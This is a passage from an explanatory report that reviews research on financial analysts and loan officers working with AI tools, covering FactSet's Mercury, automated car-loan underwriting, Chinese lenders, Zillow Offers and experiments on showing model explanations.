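The loss of accuracy is better supported than the gain in speed. When the researchers instead adjusted for company, analyst and brokerage month by month, accuracy still fell by 0.184, but the gain in speed disappeared. The smallest estimated fall in accuracy, 0.097, came from a version that allowed for each analyst's usual record on each company, and it was only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.1).

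All of these figures are relative to other reports. If analysts who cite other vendors improved by using ChatGPT, the FactSet reports would fall behind without getting worse. The researchers ran the same tests on reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ and found no significant change in accuracy. This makes a general shift among users of data platforms an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that FactSet forecasts got worse in absolute terms.

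### Citing the platform and using the AI

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cite FactSet, but not whether anyone had asked Mercury, its AI, a question. An analyst can take a price chart from FactSet without using the AI.

The evidence that analysts actually used the AI is fairly weak. After the launch, a commercial AI detector flagged FactSet reports somewhat more often, and their sentences became slightly more uniform, which is typical of machine-written text. Neither change is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers also interviewed a junior analyst who used the AI every day. But by the end of FactSet's 2024 financial year, its preview programme for AI products had only a little over 50 clients.

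Analysts also chose whether to cite FactSet. The share of reports citing it rose from about 25 percent to nearly 50 percent, so the later group includes many reports that would not have cited it before. The researchers therefore dropped analysts who switched and compared those who always cited FactSet with those who never did. Accuracy still fell, by 0.100.

If many of the analysts citing FactSet didn't use Mercury, its effect on those who did is probably larger than estimated. Some of the estimated effect may also not be due to AI if FactSet changed something else at the same time.

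### Why busy analysts did worse

Xue and colleagues think the problem is analysts' limited attention. Mercury finds more material, but analysts have no more time to verify it and turn it into one forecast. The material may also conflict, for example when a chart shows rising orders and a table shows rising costs. The researchers scored each item in a report as pointing to higher earnings (+1), lower earnings (−1) or neither (0), and measured how widely the scores spread. The spread grew in FactSet reports after the launch, and reports with a wider spread were less accurate.

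If attention is the constraint, the busiest analysts should suffer most. The researchers split the sample by workload in three ways:

| Heavy versus light workload | Change in accuracy, heavy | Change in accuracy, light | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows many companies versus few | −0.174 | +0.044 | 0.03 |
| Small team versus large team | −0.191 | −0.020 | 0.07 |
| Revises two or more companies that day versus one | −0.205 | −0.066 | 0.09 |

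The falls under a heavy workload are all statistically significant, and none of the changes under a light workload are. The differences between heavy and light workloads are less certain. The p-values in the table are one-sided, so they count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, and none would then be below 0.05. All three splits show differences in the same direction, which strengthens the evidence, but the splits overlap because an analyst with many companies also has more busy days.

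The researchers then asked whether the information itself had become worse. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to forecast earnings from the number of positive and negative signals in each report, the company's past results and share price data, and the recent average forecast of other analysts. They did this 100 times, each time training the model on a different 70 percent of the data and testing it on the rest.

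The model was slightly more accurate than the analysts overall, with a root mean squared error of 1.85 compared with 2.14. In these tests, the analysts' accuracy on FactSet reports fell by 0.100 after the launch, while the model's did not change significantly (+0.018). The model's accuracy also did not fall on reports by busy analysts.

This is useful evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned from later events, because its training data covered the whole period. The model may also have relied mostly on past earnings and other analysts' forecasts, so its performance would have held steady even if the material in the reports had become worthless. In a more direct test, the researchers found that positive and negative signals in FactSet reports predicted the next year's change in earnings about as well after the launch as before, so there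 is no sign that the AI was filling reports with misleading signals.

Overload is therefore a plausible explanation, but so is complacency, because complacent analysts would also do worse than a model given the same information. Dell'Acqua's theory predicts the pattern in the table, since busy people find checking a greater burden and do less of it. The researchers looked for signs of haste and found that accuracy fell no more in reports published soon after earnings. That doesn't rule out complacency, because an analyst can take a week over a report and still not check the AI's part of it.

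The two explanations call for different remedies. An overloaded analyst needs fewer companies or a tool that ranks the evidence, while a complacent one needs a reason to check. Xue and colleagues suggest, but did not test, limiting how many companies an analyst handles at once, reviewing reports more strictly when the evidence conflicts, and designing tools that reconcile signals rather than only returning more of them.

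### "Man + Machine"

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found clear gains from combining analysts with AI, but the researchers combined the two themselves. They trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators, using machine-learning methods from before the chatbot era.

In IR Impact's article on their work, *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the researchers say they excluded analysts' forecasts from the AI's inputs. They compared the AI's forecasts with analysts' target prices from 2001 to 2018. The AI came closer to the actual share price in 54.5 percent of cases.

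Analysts did better than the AI on small and rarely traded companies, on those with many intangible assets such as research and know-how, and on companies or industries in distress. In these cases, public figures leave out much of what matters, or there are few similar past examples to learn from. The AI did better when there was a lot of public information to process.

Analysts' predictable biases explain only a small part of the AI's lead. According to Maryland Smith's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), correcting for these biases raised the share of cases that analysts won from 45.5 percent, the figure implied by the AI's record, to 46.5 percent.

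The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs. The combined model beat 57.8 percent of analysts' forecasts, and Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarises finance research, reports that it beat the AI-only model in 54.8 percent of cases. These win rates are modest, and a narrow win counts the same as a large one. The combined model was more impressive at avoiding big mistakes. Maryland Smith reports that it avoided about 90 percent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 percent of the AI's. A 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues defines an extreme error as one larger than 90 percent of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years.

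This is a different kind of complementarity from an analyst using a tool. The analysts made their forecasts without seeing the AI's, and the model learned from past cases how much weight to give the analysts' forecasts. Because the model produced the final figure, rather than a person as in decision support, neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion could reduce the gain.

Keeping the two forecasts separate also preserves information. Suppose a share will be worth $50 in a year. The AI forecasts $60 and the analyst, working alone, forecasts $44. The average is $52, so most of the error cancels out. If the analyst instead sees the AI's forecast first and moves halfway towards it, to $52, the average is $56, because the AI's error now affects both forecasts. The analyst's forecast is now more accurate but less useful to anyone who wants to combine it with the AI's.

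Cao and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use. Vendors began selling data such as satellite images of shop car parks, which analysts need machine learning to process. Once this data was available for a company, analysts covering it improved relative to the AI-only model, mainly those at brokerages that had hired people with AI skills. The researchers did not observe which analysts used the data, but the result suggests that analysts can benefit from machine-processed information when their employer has AI expertise.

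A combined model also needs good analysts to keep producing forecasts. Grennan and Michaely (2021) found that analysts whose stocks had more data available were more likely to leave the profession, especially if they were highly accurate.

### Language models as forecasters of earnings

A language model can also make the forecast itself. Christ and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and co-authors in which GPT-4 read financial statements without company names. The model correctly predicted the change in next year's earnings in 60 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for the analysts' average forecast.

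Results on company press releases are more mixed. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings releases that 1,000 companies issued over two years. About half of that period fell after April 2023, when the model's training data ended. They asked the model to pick the three most informative sentences, calculate the three most relevant financial measures, forecast the following year's earnings and state its confidence.

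The model's forecasts were nearly as accurate as analysts' when it picked the measures analysts usually emphasise, but less accurate than theirs when it did not. A one standard deviation increase in the overlap between the model's measures and the analysts' was associated with a 16.8 percent smaller error. Before relying on a forecast, an analyst could therefore check which figures it rests on. The model's stated confidence is a less reliable guide because, although it was higher when the reasoning was better, it did not systematically fall for releases after April 2023, when the forecasts became less accurate.

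Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, tested 13 openly available models on quarterly company reports. The models' forecasts did not consistently beat those of individual analysts. The models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

In one version of the test, Wang and colleagues gave the models the analysts' consensus and asked them only to adjust it. The share of forecasts within the range of the analysts' own rose from 41.1 to 59.5 percent, but the average error also rose. An analyst who judges forecasts by whether they look reasonable would therefore tend to accept the less accurate ones.

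Management's choice of words can also sway a model. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote artificial earnings announcements and varied the tone of the commentary without adding any information. In five of six very small models, tone affected the forecast more than whether earnings had beaten expectations did. Larger models may be less affected, but it is sensible to test one before using it on press releases, which companies write to make a good impression.

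### Analysts' doubts, and a study that found gains

Few analysts let AI make their forecasts. Christ and colleagues surveyed 190 sell-side analysts from 140 firms and found that 58 percent used AI at least "a little", but the average answer was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). Less than 3 percent said AI was mainly used for independent forecasts. In interviews, analysts described using it to learn about a new industry, collect figures from filings and tidy up the language of reports.

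Xue and colleagues also cite the same survey's findings that about 55 percent of analysts had concerns about accuracy or bias and only 9 percent reported that AI improved their forecasts. These are opinions, and few analysts can easily tell how accurate they would have been without the tool. Use may also have grown since then. *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 93 percent of 529 finance professionals were using or evaluating AI, but that survey came from Hebbia, an AI vendor, and also covered bankers and asset managers.

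The strongest evidence against the analysts' doubts comes from Italy, which banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. Bertomeu and co-authors compared analysts' work during the ban with their work at other times. They found less AI-written text in Italian analysts' reports during the ban, and their results indicate that access to ChatGPT made forecasts more accurate.

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tools affect analysts' attention. Analysts used ChatGPT mainly for routine work such as summarising, which frees up attention, while Mercury gives them more information to process, which demands more of it. This fits the finding that analysts with a light workload lost no significant accuracy with FactSet. The attention theory explains why busy analysts did worse, but no group in the FactSet study, including analysts with a light workload, clearly forecast better with the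 platform.

The studies also differ in that FactSet gave analysts a new tool, while the Italian ban took away one that some were already using. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had just lost a chatbot did worse than people who had never had one. The sudden removal could likewise explain some of the loss of accuracy in Italy. But ChatGPT was only about four months old at the time, so few analysts can have become very dependent on it.

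The results suggest that AI helps analysts when it saves them work, and that extra information helps only those with time to process it. In a preliminary draft, the economist Yuhan Ye finds that human analysts benefit more than algorithms as information improves, which complicates this conclusion. But Ye studies the information available about companies in general, not a tool that gives a particular analyst more of it.

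None of these studies measured whether analysts lose skill over years of using AI. *The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), an opinion essay from CFA Institute, raises that risk for investment management. A brokerage could collect much of the missing evidence itself by having analysts record one forecast before opening the tool and another afterwards. It could then see for which companies and on which days the tool improved accuracy. It would also have the independent forecasts needed to build a combined model like that of Cao and colleagues.

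## Companies that let the model decide alone

In Cao and colleagues' combined forecasts, analysts supplied an opinion and a model set the final figure. Some lenders have let a model make the whole decision, with nobody reading the application.

If a model predicts defaults better than loan officers do from the same file, the officers will probably struggle to spot its errors. They also cost money, get tired and have their own interests, such as meeting a monthly target. As the model improves, they have fewer errors to catch and, according to Dell'Acqua's theory, less reason to look for them. A lender that has an officer review every file would then spend more and get worse decisions.

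### Car loans assigned at random

The best evidence for this argument comes from an American car lender that launched an automated system in 2013 but kept its human underwriters, the employees who assess applications and set the terms. The lender randomly assigned each application to the machine or a person with equal probability, so Jansen, Nguyen and Shams could compare the two on the same kinds of borrowers in *Rise of the Machines* (2025).

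The lender buys its loans from car dealers. A customer applies for credit at the dealership, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, and those that want the loan bid for it. The study, as Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) presented it at a Federal Reserve conference, included about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

The researchers measured profit as the present value of the borrower's payments, plus anything the lender recovered after a default, minus what the lender had paid for the loan. Loans underwritten by humans made a profit of 26.4 percent of the sum invested. Loans underwritten by the machine made 2.7 percentage points more, or about $2,910 instead of $2,640 on a $10,000 loan. The machine's loans were 1.6 points less likely to default, even though their interest rates were 0.44 points higher. The researchers had to estimate part of the profit because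 many loans were still running, but the machine's lead was still 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their term.

The lender apparently did not lose business by charging more, even though a dealer can take another bid. According to an early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), the machine ended up with about as many loans as the humans, and managers later sent it more of the applications as their confidence in it grew.

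Jansen and colleagues think the underwriters did worse partly because their interests differed from the lender's. In a critique of the study, the economist Sasha Indarte (2021) notes that the lender paid them an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. Suppose an underwriter can offer a rate that wins one auction in five and earns the lender $2,900, or a lower rate that wins one in four and earns $2,200. The lower rate reduces the lender's expected profit per bid from $580 to $550, but it raises the underwriter's expected commission from $8.20 to $10.25.

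The lender required underwriters to get an exception and charge more if a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125 percent of the car's value. Loans from human underwriters clustered just below that limit. In that range, the machine's lead in profit was 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for other loans in the same analysis.

The underwriters also trailed the machine by more on complicated applications. In the 2021 figures, the machine's lead was 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The published version reports that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. These results are evidence against the common view that software should handle the routine files and people should handle the hard ones.

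Indarte points out that complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate, so the wider gap could again reflect incentives rather than ability. If so, the lender could have recovered some of the profit by changing how it paid people. She also wanted data on rejected applicants, which would help confirm that the assignment was random. She asks whether a machine would do worse in lending that depends more on soft information, such as small-business loans.

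The experiment also did not test decision support. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that the human underwriters used the lender's guidelines on how to value factors such as income and credit score. The machine handled a separate set of applications. Underwriters who had seen its recommendation might have done better than the machine or the underwriters working alone. The profit also went to the lender, and some of it came from borrowers who paid higher interest.

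### Why officers lose to a model on hard data

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Miao Liu (2020) studied loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender, where it was easier to separate officers' ability from the effects of their incentives. All borrowers paid 24 to 25 percent interest a year, so officers could not cut rates and mainly decided how much to lend. Their bonuses depended on the revenue from loans they approved. The lender assigned applicants to officers at random and stored all 70 items of coded data that an officer could see, such as age, credit history and cash flow. Officers could also see photographs of the business and phone the borrower.

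Liu trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict repayment from the coded data. Using loans left out of the training data, Liu calculated what the lender would have earned by giving the largest loans to the borrowers the model ranked highest. The officers had made a profit of 15.6 percent, and the model would have made 21.5 percent, or 38 percent more. A linear regression on the same data would have made only 13.5 percent. The trees probably did better because they can use combinations of facts, for example if a degree matters more in one industry than in another.

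The officers used far less of the data than the model did. Of the 205 variables, counting each category separately, 147 were useful to the model, while individual officers relied on between 25 and 56. Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a sharp fall in cash flow. Such news does indicate risk, since 28 percent of borrowers who defaulted had some, compared with 16 percent of those who did not. But officers ranked these borrowers lower than the model did and lent them too little. Officers who had handled more applications were, if anything, more biased.

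Liu's model, unlike the car lender's machine, was never used to make loans. To calculate its profits, Liu had to estimate how repayment changes when the same borrower gets a larger loan, and did so by using the fact that some officers were more generous than others towards the same mix of applicants. The 38 percent is therefore less certain than the result for car loans, although Liu reports that the findings hold over the plausible range of estimates.

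The officers did have information that the model lacked. The part of their decisions that the coded data could not explain still predicted repayment, and predicted it best for borrowers with striking bad news. A sudden drop in cash flow, for example, gave an officer a reason to phone and ask about it.

Liu found a way to use officers' soft information while leaving the final decision to the model. The model did better when trained only on loans made by the officers who were best at gathering this information than when trained on everyone's loans. It had presumably learned which coded facts tend to accompany what a good officer finds out. A lender using this approach still needs some officers to make loans, because those loans provide the training data.

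### A lender that brought its officers back

At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the model has made recommendations and officers have made the decisions. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the loans the lender approved in 2024.

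Chen and colleagues do not report that the model had failed. They explain that regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24 percent, so the model had less room to offset risk by charging risky borrowers more. Competition had also increased, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests an amount and a rate even when it recommends refusing the loan. The company assigns each application to a loan officer at random. The officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, decides, and writes down the reasons. An approved loan is a credit line that the borrower can draw on as needed.

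To put a value on an officer's departure from the model, the researchers compare the actual profit with a hypothetical one:

contribution = (actual profit − profit on the model's terms) / amount the borrower drew.

In their example, the model recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew ¥100,000, and the company made ¥5,933. The researchers assume that with half the limit, the borrower would have drawn half as much. At the model's higher rate, ¥50,000 would have earned ¥3,491. The officer's changes therefore added ¥2,442, or 2.44 percent of the amount drawn.

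Officers' changes contributed an average of 0.21 percent over 18,490 loans. The company made an average of ¥13,153 per loan, about 9 percent more than the ¥12,109 it would have made on the model's terms. But the officer's changes reduced the profit in about 43 percent of cases. Officers lent more than the model recommended, at lower rates and for longer. They also made loans that the model had recommended refusing, which accounted for 61 percent of the sample.

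These figures probably overstate the officers' contributions. In the example, the officer does better than the model by lending twice as much, but the calculation counts no return for the model on the other ¥50,000, which the company could have lent to someone else. Differences in loan size account for more than a third of the variation in officers' contributions.

The calculation also undervalues the model's refusals. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to another borrower at the average rate, but they apply the actual borrower's repayment record to that hypothetical loan. The calculation therefore shows little benefit from turning away someone who later fails to pay.

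Missed payments matter less at this company than at most lenders. It nearly always recovers at least the principal, because it pursues debtors through their relatives and the courts, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. This may be why so many approvals that overrode the model were profitable. When a default costs the lender less, an override can break even at a lower chance of repayment. A lender that loses most of its money when a borrower defaults should not expect the same result.

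The sample contains only approved loans, because privacy law does not let the company keep data on rejected applicants. According to the company, officers rarely refuse someone the model would accept, so the sample is missing few disagreements. But those are the cases where an officer might have prevented a bad loan. The company could get much better evidence by letting the model decide alone on a random share of applications, as the car lender did.

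### When the officers' changes helped

The comparison between kinds of loans is more reliable than the average, because errors in the hypothetical profit affect all of them. Chen and colleagues used a language model to identify the topics of officers' comments, and looked for signs of conflicting interests, algorithm aversion and fatigue. The table shows how much higher or lower the officer's contribution was for loans with each feature, in yuan per ¥100,000 drawn.

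| Feature of the loan | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +366 | +263 | +479 |
| Comment discusses business prospects | +215 | +22 | +466 |
| Comment mentions family support | +460 | +204 | +787 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +219 | +267 | +154 |
| Officer and borrower share a home province | −998 | −1,569 | −306 |
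| Application came from a remote area | −596 | −884 | −203 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Officer decided at a peak hour | −233 | −1 | −603 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | −385 | −221 | −846 |

All the full-year effects are statistically significant. Soft information helped, including explanations of lawsuits like the one in the bakery example. But its effects were modest, at most 7.5 percent of a standard deviation, while sharing a home province had a negative effect of 16 percent of a standard deviation. All twelve features together explain only about 3 percent of the variation among loans.

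The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Chen and colleagues treat a borrower's existing loans elsewhere as a sign of aversion. They reason that the AI should be better at such complicated cases, so an officer who trusts it would leave its terms alone. But having other loans is a fact about the borrower, and officers may just find these borrowers hard to judge. The second sign, asking for documents that the AI has already processed, could reflect distrust or sensible checking, and its effect was no longer significant when the researchers included all the features at once.

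In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated its officers. Until then, its evaluations had no explicit measure of loan quality, and officers had reason to approve as many loans as they could. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate of loans from the previous 12 months. In the second half of the year, comments on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and personal ties and remote areas did less damage. But the effects of peer pressure, peak hours and borrowers' other loans became worse. The researchers suggest that officers evaluated on loan quality relied less on the AI and found decisions more tiring.

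The study compares two half-years, without a group of officers whose pay stayed the same. Around the same time, the company also separated its lending department from the one that recruits borrowers, which could have reduced pressure to approve loans. The study also left out loans with unpaid balances, which probably removed more loans from the second half. The results fit the view that pay affects how officers use their discretion, and they suggest that a pay reform can solve one problem and worsen another.

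A field experiment on trade credit, which suppliers extend to their customers, provides stronger evidence that human discretion can help. Chen and colleagues report that Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of a group of lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation, and that credit risk fell further for those lenders.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

In 2018 the American property website Zillow started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes directly from their owners and resold them. Owners got a quick sale. Zillow had to forecast each home's resale price months ahead, and it used a pricing model to do so.

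According to BloombergQuint, Zillow at first had a team of property experts at headquarters vet the model's offers, but it cut back these checks to get offers out faster, save money and buy more homes. In early 2021 the model underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low to win as many homes as Zillow wanted.

Managers then pushed for more purchases. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, described a plan called Project Ketchup to catch up with the competitor Opendoor. In the Journal's account, quoted by the blog Views by the Bay (2021), people familiar with the matter said Zillow planned to offer prices well above the market value estimated by its algorithm and analysts. Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, just as the market was turning.

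In autumn 2021 Zillow paused its home purchases, and two weeks later it closed the business, Zillow Offers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow Offers had lost more than $380 million in the third quarter. The Real Deal (2022), a property trade publication, put the loss at about $880 million. Zillow lost an average of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest, and cut 2,000 jobs, a quarter of its staff.

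Zillow first blamed the failure on a shortage of labour to renovate the homes (Fortune, 2021). Its chief executive, Rich Barton, then said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that the company thought growth would need too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. Analysts cited by Fortune (2022) thought Zillow had overpaid because it believed its own inflated forecasts.

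The Journal's account is hard to reconcile with that last explanation. If managers knowingly paid more than the model's estimate, Zillow would have lost less by following the model. Each account could be true of different homes, but without the offer and estimate for each home, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the losses.

A commentary in GeekWire argues that Zillow overpaid for houses even though its model was accurate on average, because homeowners accepted its offers mainly when they were too high. Suppose two houses look the same in the data, but one is worth $320,000 and the other $280,000 because it has a damp cellar. The model offers $300,000 for each, the correct average. Only the owner of the damp house accepts, so Zillow overpays by $20,000. An expert who visited could have noticed the damp cellar.

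This problem would have existed from the start, yet Zillow Offers had helped the company to a record profit of $52 million in the first quarter of 2021, according to Fortune. Rising prices may have hidden the problem, because a house bought for $20,000 too much still makes money if the market rises by $30,000 before the resale. The problem therefore helps explain why the losses were so large once the market turned, but not why the forecasts missed the turn.

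According to the reports, Zillow's managers weakened the expert check. If the Journal's sources are right, they also overrode the model's prices to buy more homes, much as the car underwriters cut rates to win more loans. So the case is weaker proof than people often suggest that a company should not let an algorithm decide alone.

### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

Examples from single companies are weak evidence for a general rule. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

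The researchers compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so the AI helped the people who used it. But an employer free to choose would have done better, on average, to use only the stronger of the two.

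The result depended heavily on which was stronger. Where people were better alone, adding AI improved on both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the studies in the review shows both patterns with the same design and AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
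| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The case for replacement rests on this assumption, which fits Dell'Acqua's finding that recruiters were mostly wrong when they overruled the better algorithm. Designers often add explanations and confidence ratings to help people judge, but these made no significant difference on average.

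The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and models did worse than the stronger of the two alone in decisions between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. In creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the combinations did slightly better, though that gain could be due to chance. A result about loan approvals may therefore not apply to drafting a credit report.

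The average may not hold for a bank, because the experiments varied enormously and many used crowdworkers on tasks invented for the study. The review also had to leave out work that neither people nor AI can do alone. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, which is more promising than having both make the same decision. Those three showed a small average gain that was far from statistically significant.

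The experiments also predate today's much stronger models. As models improve, they outperform people on more tasks, and the experiments found that human involvement made results worse on such tasks. This favours letting the AI decide alone, at least where the person and the AI work from the same information.

### What people can still add

A loan officer often has information that the model lacks, and better processing of the model's data cannot replace it. The results from Zhejiang and the trade-credit experiment support this, as does the finding in Liu's data that officers' unexplained decisions predicted repayment.

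But a model can process soft information once somebody has written it down, as Chen and colleagues showed by using a language model to sort the officers' comments. A lender could feed the comments into its credit model and let the model set their weight. The officer would then interview applicants without judging them, which might reduce the damage from hometown ties and approval targets, although an officer could still slant the comments. Current language models could also conduct some of the interviews.

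It is unclear how well this would work. Borrowers may be less open with a machine, and once they learn which stories raise a credit limit, more of them will tell those stories. Someone would still have to check, for example, whether daughters who promised to help with repayments have the money.

People may also be more useful when conditions change, because a model trained on past loans or house prices can then go wrong. A loan officer may notice the problem before enough loans go bad for the data to show it. Borrower data can also become less reliable in a crisis. If a lender lets customers skip payments, for instance, a borrower who has lost a job can keep a clean credit record. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei uses the uncertainty of borrower data during the COVID-19 pandemic to study why car lenders differ so much in how far they automate.

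This argument supports having people who watch the model's results and can stop it, but it does not require an officer on every file in normal times. People are also not always better in a crisis, as Zillow's managers showed. In Liu's test, a model that started without data and learned from each month's loans began to beat the officers in the sixth month. A lender might therefore need its officers most in the first months after a large change, and less once the model has learned from new loans.

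That plan works only if the lender can still find officers. The Zhejiang company could bring human judgement back after two and a half years of full automation because it hired experienced people from other financial institutions, rather than the officers it had employed before 2021. If its competitors had also automated their lending, there might have been nobody to hire. A lender can rely on others to train its future officers only if some of them still use officers themselves. The profit comparisons in these studies leave out the cost of losing that training.

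Accountability is a less convincing reason to have a person review every application. Refused applicants should be able to reach someone who can explain the decision and correct a false record, and someone has to answer for the model's mistakes. An officer who approves whatever the model recommends serves neither purpose. The people who tested the model and chose its cut-off can better answer for its mistakes, and an officer who handles only complaints has more time to investigate each one.

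People also have to choose the model's objective. The car lender's model earned more partly by charging more, and Indarte warns that algorithmic lending can widen racial disparities. A more accurate forecast of default does not determine how much a lender should charge its poorest customers. Managers can decide that when they set the model's objective and limits, before any application arrives.

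## How to present a model's score to loan officers

Many lenders use models but leave the final decision to a person, especially on mortgages and other large loans. They can show that person a recommendation alone, a score out of 100, the reasons for the score, or a control for changing it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Four experiments with people who assess borrowers tested different ways to achieve this.

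### Showing the model's reasons

An explanation usually lists the facts that affected the score most. For the bakery, these might be the lawsuit on its record, its short history and its steady card sales. An officer who knows that the lawsuit has ended can then see that it still affected the score. But a list of plausible reasons can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers gave evaluators either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either showed or withheld the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, but the size of the gain differed across the four combinations.

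In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who saw the rationale did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than those who did not, but more of their overrides improved the decision.

The evaluators benefited most from noticing when the algorithm's reasons contradicted its recommendation. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm recommends refusing an applicant and lists a steady job, a record without missed payments and a recent change of address as its main factors. Two of these three factors favour the applicant, which gives the evaluator a reason to look at the file again that the recommendation alone would not.

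Wang and colleagues found that differences in how people and models think led to more disagreement but not to better joint decisions, although these differences are often given as a reason to have a human reviewer. An evaluator who gives more weight to an applicant's age than the algorithm does will often disagree with it, but may be wrong as often as right. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, which is consistent with the arithmetic of overrides.

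Showing the rationale also changed which mistakes remained. According to Lu, the better-aimed overrides reduced rejections of applicants who would have repaid, without significantly increasing approvals of applicants who later defaulted. This helps the applicants who would otherwise have been refused, but even a statistically insignificant increase in defaults can be expensive for the lender. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, overrides lead to 30 more loans that are repaid and two more that default. A lender that gains $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default comes out $12,000 ahead. With four more defaults it loses $6,000, and an experiment would need many thousands of loans to tell two from four.

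### Reasons together with a fuller file

Explanations may work only if officers have something to check them against. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators received, whether the machine's output came with an explanation, and whether people and machine worked together.

Evaluators who received both explanations and a lot of information reduced the default rate significantly below that of the machine alone. Those who received only one of the two did not improve on the machine's decisions.

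Lu and Zhang explain this with dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate thought. In their analysis, the combination prompted evaluators to think again. The explanation drew their attention to a new feature, which they connected with facts they had overlooked. For example, a machine might count frequent phone use at 3 a.m. against an applicant, while the file shows that the applicant works night shifts. An evaluator without the explanation would have no reason to connect the two facts, and one with a less detailed file would not know about the shifts.

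This may also help explain why stock analysts became less accurate relative to their peers after gaining material from FactSet. Extra information is more useful if the screen shows people which part of it to question. But an evaluator needs time to go back to the file, and a busy loan officer may not have that time.

The rethinking also narrowed gender gaps. Whether that helps women depends on whom the evaluators favoured before. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured female applicants, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about who repays. Where evaluators already favour women, narrowing the gap reduces women's advantage. A lender should therefore look at approvals and repayment separately for men and women, because the size of the gap alone does not show whether decisions became fairer.

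The two experiments do not fully agree. Wang and colleagues report that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, whereas Lu and Zhang found no gain from explanations or extra information on their own. Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang worked on both experiments, so the results are not fully independent evidence that explanations help.

Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and at AccComp they may have encouraged reliance. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied how misleading explanations can manipulate users' trust in an opaque model.

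These results are compatible if explanations help people mainly by exposing mistakes. A crowdworker who knows nothing about the case can only judge whether the reasons sound sensible, and reasons for a wrong answer often sound sensible too. An officer with a full file can check each reason against the facts. If so, having a language model turn the list of factors into a fluent paragraph would make it easier to read, but might hide the contradictions that helped Wang's evaluators find mistakes.

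### Hiding the score

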